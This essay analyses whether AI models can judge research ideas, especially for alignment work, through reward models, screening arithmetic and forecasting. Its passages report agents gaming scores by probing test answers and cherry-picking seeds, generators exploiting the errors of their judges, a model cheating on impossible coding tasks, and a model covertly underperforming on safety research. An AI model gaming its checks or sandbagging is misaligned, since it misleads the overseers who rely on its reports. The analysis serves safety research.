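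Ratings by language models are a poor substitute for human ratings as training data. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a reward model on each set of ratings. The reward models trained on one researcher's ratings put 77% to 80% of pairs of ideas in the same order as that researcher did, and about 75% in the same order as the other researcher. Those trained on a language model's ratings matched the researchers on only 46% to 67% of pairs.

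The study included only two people, so it can't show how widely such preferences are shared. But a judge trained on another model's ratings may mostly learn that model's taste.

### How a generator exploits its judge

Any learned judge makes errors, and a generator trained on its scores can learn to exploit those errors. The judge's score is *J* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the idea's real quality and *E* is the judge's error. Training rewards a higher *J*, whether it comes from *Q* or *E*. If one change to the generator would raise *Q* by 1 point, and another would add impressive detail that raises *E* by 3 points without changing *Q*, training will favor the second change.

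Using the same judge only to select ideas is safer. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and both follow normal curves with the same spread, an idea that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point above average in quality. The judge's errors halve the gain but don't remove it. This was roughly the situation in the study by Foster and colleagues, where the judge chose among changes that had not been adapted to its preferences through training. Once a generator is trained against the judge, error and quality are no longer independent, because training favors whatever raises the score most easily.

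Goel and colleagues observed this. A frozen copy of their generator graded its plans, and the scores kept rising throughout training. From about step 120, however, they diverged from the scores of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader that had no part in the training. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The stronger grader also rated the plans as becoming less efficient in cost and effort, while the weaker one rated them as improving. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. But developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to check with, so they would have to rely on human experts.

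Gu and colleagues list other ways for a generator to earn undeserved rewards: polishing its wording, repackaging known work, and claiming to have run experiments that it didn't. To prevent this, a second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model sees it, and a third model deducts points for faults such as unsupported claims, lack of novelty and poor feasibility. These checks make exploitation harder, but the third model also makes errors, which the generator could learn to exploit.

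The evidence that this produced better ideas is weak. One of the two PhD researchers preferred the trained generator's idea to one by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be luck.

The tournament used by Tong and colleagues makes it hard to notice when a model is exploiting the judge. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the ideas are getting better, getting worse or just becoming more appealing to the judge. Telling these apart requires an outside test, and the outside judges in that study were also language models, which may share some of the training judge's errors.

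Measured results offer more protection, but generators can exploit them too. Early in the work by Si and colleagues, models several times changed a program so that its input leaked information about the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers stopped this by fixing the code that measured the results. In the study by Mule and colleagues, a judge trained without examples of reasoning stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the reward for correct formatting. When the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Anyone who read the output could see these tricks. An idea that merely sounds important is harder to catch, because the judge's error can't be traced to a line of code.

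### Does the skill carry over to hard-to-verify research?

An alignment team needs good judgment most where it can't measure success. The trained judges and generators have transferred somewhat to new tasks, but mostly to ones that somebody can score. A judge trained on citations also predicted review scores, and training a generator on medical goals raised its score on machine-learning goals by 15%. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues tested their judges on safety proposals like those in TASTE.

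Some transfer is plausible, because noticing a missing control or asking which of two explanations is right helps in almost any experiment, and rubrics or project histories may teach these habits. But a judge trained on benchmark results may learn that a certain optimizer tends to win, which won't help it decide whether a study of deception matters. Benchmarks are least able to teach the part of taste that concerns importance, because whoever chose the benchmark has already decided what is worth improving.

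One developer of the test by Baig and colleagues argued in an online discussion that AI companies will build many tests of taste on problems with clear scores, because such tests are easy to build. The developer expected models to improve on these tests, perhaps without getting better at hard-to-verify work. The developer also doubted that training for one hard-to-verify test helps much with others, since models would probably already be much stronger if it did. On this view, safety researchers need their own tests and labels.

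A critic in the same discussion objected that a test of taste in safety research is almost the same as a test of research taste in general, and that Anthropic could use it to improve its models. Better taste would also speed up research on making AI more capable. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a lab that picks better experiments needs to run fewer of them. Some training data is already meant to improve AI's ability to do this research. *RSI-Prime* (2026) extracts decisions from records of model-training experiments, including which data to use and how to respond to disappointing results.

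The developer accepted part of this objection. Capabilities research also has problems that are hard to verify, and taste may generalize more in the future. A large collection of hard-to-verify tests would help labs find training methods that work on problems outside the collection. But the developer expected safety researchers to use TASTE's method for collecting labels much more than capabilities researchers would, and thought the latter would probably discover it anyway.

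Both sides' arguments depend on how well taste transfers between safety and capabilities research. If it transfers poorly, models can learn something from safety researchers' labels that they won't learn elsewhere, and training on those labels does little for capabilities. If it transfers well, the labels speed up both kinds of research but are less necessary, because a model could learn most of the skill from benchmark results. The case for collecting them is therefore strongest if the developer is right that transfer is poor. Transfer could also work in only one direction. For example, a model trained to judge safety proposals might learn to recognize weak evidence of any kind, while one trained on benchmark scores might learn little about safety.

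Researchers could test this by training one judge on benchmark results and another on safety researchers' preferences, then testing both on new problems of each kind. They would need many more labeled safety proposals than TASTE contains, because it has too few to distinguish even a useful improvement of 5 points from chance.

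## What happens when an alignment assistant judges ideas badly?

An alignment team may want a model's advice on proposals long before anyone knows how well its research taste transfers to safety research. If the model judges badly, its advice can be useless or misleading. If the advice is merely useless, people still have to read every proposal, and the team loses only what it spent on the assistant. Misleading advice does more harm because people act on a confident ranking and choose a worse project over a better one. The same model can cause either outcome, depending on how many proposals people skip reading because of its advice.

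### Screening a hundred proposals

Suppose a team receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound, and asks a model to reject the rest. With a standard prompt, the average model that Ho and colleagues tested approved 91.8% of strong plans and 74.0% of weak ones. With a strict prompt, it approved 36.2% of strong plans and 19.9% of weak ones. At those rates, the team would get the following results.

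| | No assistant | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals left to read | 100 | 78 | 23 |
| Sound proposals among them | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Share that are sound | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Sound proposals lost | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Proposals read for each sound one found | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

With the standard prompt, the assistant is close to useless, since the team still has to read 78 of the 100 proposals and three-quarters of those are unsound. Its rejections are some evidence that a proposal is unsound, because only 7% of rejected proposals are sound. With the strict prompt, the list is much shorter, but the assistant rejects 13 of the 20 sound proposals. About 17% of rejected proposals are then sound, compared with 20% of all 100, so a rejection is hardly any evidence against a proposal.

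A team that would accept any sound project might still prefer the strict prompt, because the team would find one in every 3.2 proposals it read. But if one of the 20 is far better than the others, the assistant has about a 64% chance of discarding it under the strict prompt. That chance would be lower if the assistant recognizes outstanding proposals more easily than sound ones.

The odds that an approved proposal is sound are the original odds multiplied by recall and divided by the false-positive rate. The original odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The standard prompt multiplies them by 0.918/0.740, or 1.24, and the strict prompt by 1.82. For 90% of approved proposals to be sound, the multiplier would have to be 36, so an assistant that approved 90% of the sound proposals could approve only 2.5% of the unsound ones.

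### Choosing one proposal out of ten

Now suppose the team has ten proposals and will fund the one with the highest score. Assume that the proposals' true values and the judge's scores both follow normal curves and have a correlation of ρ. For any two proposals, the difference in value and the difference in score also have a correlation of ρ. The judge picks the better proposal if the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

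*A* = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so that ρ = sin(π(*A* − ½)).

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the proposal with the highest score is expected to be 1.54ρ standard deviations better than average. In TASTE, the best model matched 60% of the labels and outside researchers matched 77%. If those were accuracies on ordinary pairs, ρ would be 0.31 for the model and 0.75 for the researchers. On average, the model's choice would then be 0.48 standard deviations better than the average proposal, and the researchers' choice 1.15. The model would also pick a worse-than-average proposal about 31% of the time, compared with about 7% for the researchers.

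Letting the model choose among the ten proposals gains 0.48, which is better than a random choice but 0.67 less than the team would gain by reading them all itself. The same model could help a team that has 100 proposals and time to read only ten. If the researchers read ten at random and picked their favorite, they would gain 1.15. If they read the model's top ten instead, they would gain about 1.6, as long as their errors are independent of the model's.

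The winner's score also overstates its value, because picking the highest score partly selects for the judge's errors. If the scores have the same spread as the true values, the winner of ten will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. More than two-thirds of that lead is error if the judge is 60% accurate, and a quarter is error at 77%. A team that funds the winner only if its score passes a fixed mark will therefore be disappointed more often than it would expect from the scores.

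These estimates are probably too generous, because TASTE contains only pairs with a clear difference, and such pairs are easier. If two proposals differ in value by *d* standard deviations, the judge picks the better one with probability

Φ(ρ*d*/√(2(1 − ρ²))).

Two random proposals differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. Suppose the test pairs all differ by 2.

| Accuracy in the test | Value of the top choice, if test pairs are random | Value of the top choice, if test pairs differ by 2 |
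|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 77% | 1.15 | 0.71 |

A judge that scores 60% on such clear-cut pairs would be right on about 56% of ordinary pairs. Label errors have the opposite effect, so the true figures could lie between the two columns.

### Why alignment research has more to lose

In most research, a team that backs a bad idea eventually finds out. Carlsmith argues that flawed AI work can have worse consequences in alignment than in research on making models more capable. In capabilities research, it might ruin a training run, after which the team tries again. In alignment, it might leave a critical flaw in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, and the developers may not get a second attempt.

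Bowkis and colleagues describe how choosing research directions badly could contribute to such a flaw. They imagine AI agents doing research that leads to an overall safety assessment, in the form of an estimated probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Someone has to decide which lines of research deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. People often judge such questions badly, so training agents on human approval is not enough to make the agents judge them well. In physics, later experiments often expose earlier mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

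Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents that share training data and parameters may repeat one another's errors. They also produce so much work that reviewers are under pressure to read quickly.

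In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all ten depend on the same unproven assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each paper's test, and an honest one always passes. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every model passes every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%.

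An assistant that ranks proposals one at a time could easily choose ten like these. Each might deserve its high score, so nobody would notice the problem without looking at them together. This would be more likely if the assistant strongly preferred one method.

Bowkis and colleagues argue mostly from theory. They cite current failures, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. A bad choice of direction also does less damage than a false result, because a project that merely leads nowhere only wastes the team's time. A weak project becomes dangerous when people count its results as evidence of safety, and checking those results carefully can reduce the danger.

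Carlsmith gives other reasons for hope. Much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Companies also want AI that can do biology or physics, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Researchers could then use automated experiments to improve how people check AI work, for example by testing whether a debate between two models helps a non-expert reach an answer that experts already know. These reasons apply less to conceptual work, such as identifying new threats.

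### Can cheap experiments replace taste?

If experiments take few resources and a computer can score them, a team can try many ideas instead of choosing one. If the scoring is accurate, the team can find the best of ten proposals without a judge by running them all. Running 150 random ideas would find one about 2.6 standard deviations above average, far better than a perfect judge could do by choosing among ten.

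In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this approach on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

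The researchers argue that if taste means picking directions that produce good results, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". An elegant idea may perform worse than a simple one, and the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Agents did much worse when they had to work from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and by committing to them the agents wasted computing that they could have redirected after the first bad results.

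However, people had chosen the problem and the score, and the best results came when they also gave each agent a different vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. The winning methods also did not all transfer. Of the two that the researchers tried on new tasks, one worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When they applied another to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

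Some agents also gamed the score. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments depends less on judging ideas well, but the people who design its score have to anticipate more ways of gaming it.

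In the later study by Chen and colleagues, agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. The agents still ranked a few ideas before each experiment, but a bad choice wasted only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. According to Anthropic's summary, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals by six safety researchers closed an average of 20%.

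That comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage because it sets the best of many attempts against the average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from each result. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true quality. Tests on benchmarks the agents had never seen are better evidence, and in those tests the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

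Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents, which suggests that human taste in methods adds little when agents can make hundreds of attempts. But people had already selected the ten failures and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only during days of work, when a team can't run that many attempts. For those cases they propose training models to forecast which experiments will work, which would make a team depend on a model's judgment again.

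### Many teams, the same few directions

A judge's mistakes do more damage if everyone relies on the same judge. Suppose ten teams each judge the same sound proposal with the strict prompt from the screening example, which rejects 64% of sound proposals. All ten would reject it only about 1% of the time if their judges made independent errors, but 64% of the time if they used the same model and it always gave the same answer.

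AI agents may also narrow the range of ideas before anyone judges them. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five language models write 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields, using five methods that ranged from a single prompt to a tournament between ideas. Each idea started from five published papers. The researchers converted the ideas and papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distances between them. The ideas within a research area were 7.5% closer together than human papers from the same area. They were also closer to their five starting papers than later human papers that cited those starting papers were.

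Only 10.5% of the ideas addressed a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. An alignment team that relied on such agents would mostly get new methods for studying its current questions.

Some of the difference may arise because the human papers had many authors with different knowledge and interests, and because a later paper may cite one of the five papers only for a minor point. Four of the five models were small open models. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced ideas that resembled papers with about as many citations as later human work, but its ideas were the most tightly clustered. Mathematics was an exception, with no clear narrowing within research areas. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) notes that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

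Diversity may also matter less when each attempt gets a reliable score. Chen and colleagues found that agents kept improving while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and that giving five agents different human ideas did not help. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that assigning different directions helped. But Chen's agents used a stronger model and received specific ideas instead of vague directions, so the two studies don't show how much variety a team needs.

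For now, people seem to be making the main decisions, since METR found no sign of agents setting research agendas at the four companies it assessed. But an assistant can influence an agenda without the authority to set it. If a model writes and ranks a hundred proposals, a manager who reads only the first five has left most of the decision to the model.

Companies may also delegate more as models improve. In the test on research sessions that had gone off course, Anthropic reports that its best model's suggested next step beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test covered 129 moments when the researcher was known to have taken a detour, so it can't show that the model has better judgment overall. Anthropic also argues that AI would keep speeding up research even if it never acquired good taste, because each person could direct far more work. People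 would then have less time for each decision and be more tempted to accept an assistant's ranking.

### Pilots, forecasts and human choice

A pilot experiment lets a team replace some of its judgment with evidence. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study did better when they could choose their own workflow, partly because they ran quick tests of an idea's main assumption before committing to full training. For the lie-detection plan, a few dozen lies that the model told without being told to might be enough to reveal the flaw.

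Pilots can also compensate for weak screening. Suppose a pilot passes 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, and its errors are independent of the assistant's. Of the 78 proposals that get past the standard prompt, about 28 would pass the pilot, and 58% of those would be sound. But this requires running 78 pilots, and a pilot is informative only if the important effect appears quickly and at small scale. The method that hardly improved Sonnet 4 had looked excellent on small models. A pilot also can't determine whether the question was worth asking.

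Recording an assistant's forecasts can show a team whether to trust it. Before each experiment, the assistant estimates the chance of success, and the team saves the estimate where nobody can change it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues had agents describe each method in a short paper and froze the text before the results came in, so that nobody could reinterpret the plan afterwards.

The team also needs to run a random sample of the proposals the assistant rejected, to estimate how many were sound. In the strict screening example, a sample of ten would include one or two sound proposals on average.

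A team could show fairly quickly that a good judge beats guessing. If the judge is right on 77% of pairs, the team needs about 25 independent pairs with known outcomes for an 80% chance of showing this. If it is right on 60%, the team needs about 190. Many alignment teams will never complete that many comparable projects, so they may have to pool their records.

Forecasts also work only where there is a result to compare them with. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns what those tests measure, which may not be honesty. A model might also judge badly on purpose. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Such a model could forecast well where a team can check the answer and mislead the team elsewhere, so a good record on measurable problems would be less reassuring.

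Having people choose the problems addresses the part of the decision that pilots and forecasts can't. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends that a named researcher answer for each question a team pursues, be able to give reasons for pursuing it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. Its reason is that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. The researcher should also have read the work that the choice depends on.

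Requiring a researcher to sign off on the choice would not achieve much if the researcher always approved the assistant's top proposal. A team could have its researchers score a few proposals before they see the assistant's ranking, then record how often they change their minds and how the projects turn out. Experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, so human choice does not guarantee quality. But people who read independently are less likely to all make the model's mistake, and the team could look more closely at the proposals they disagree about.
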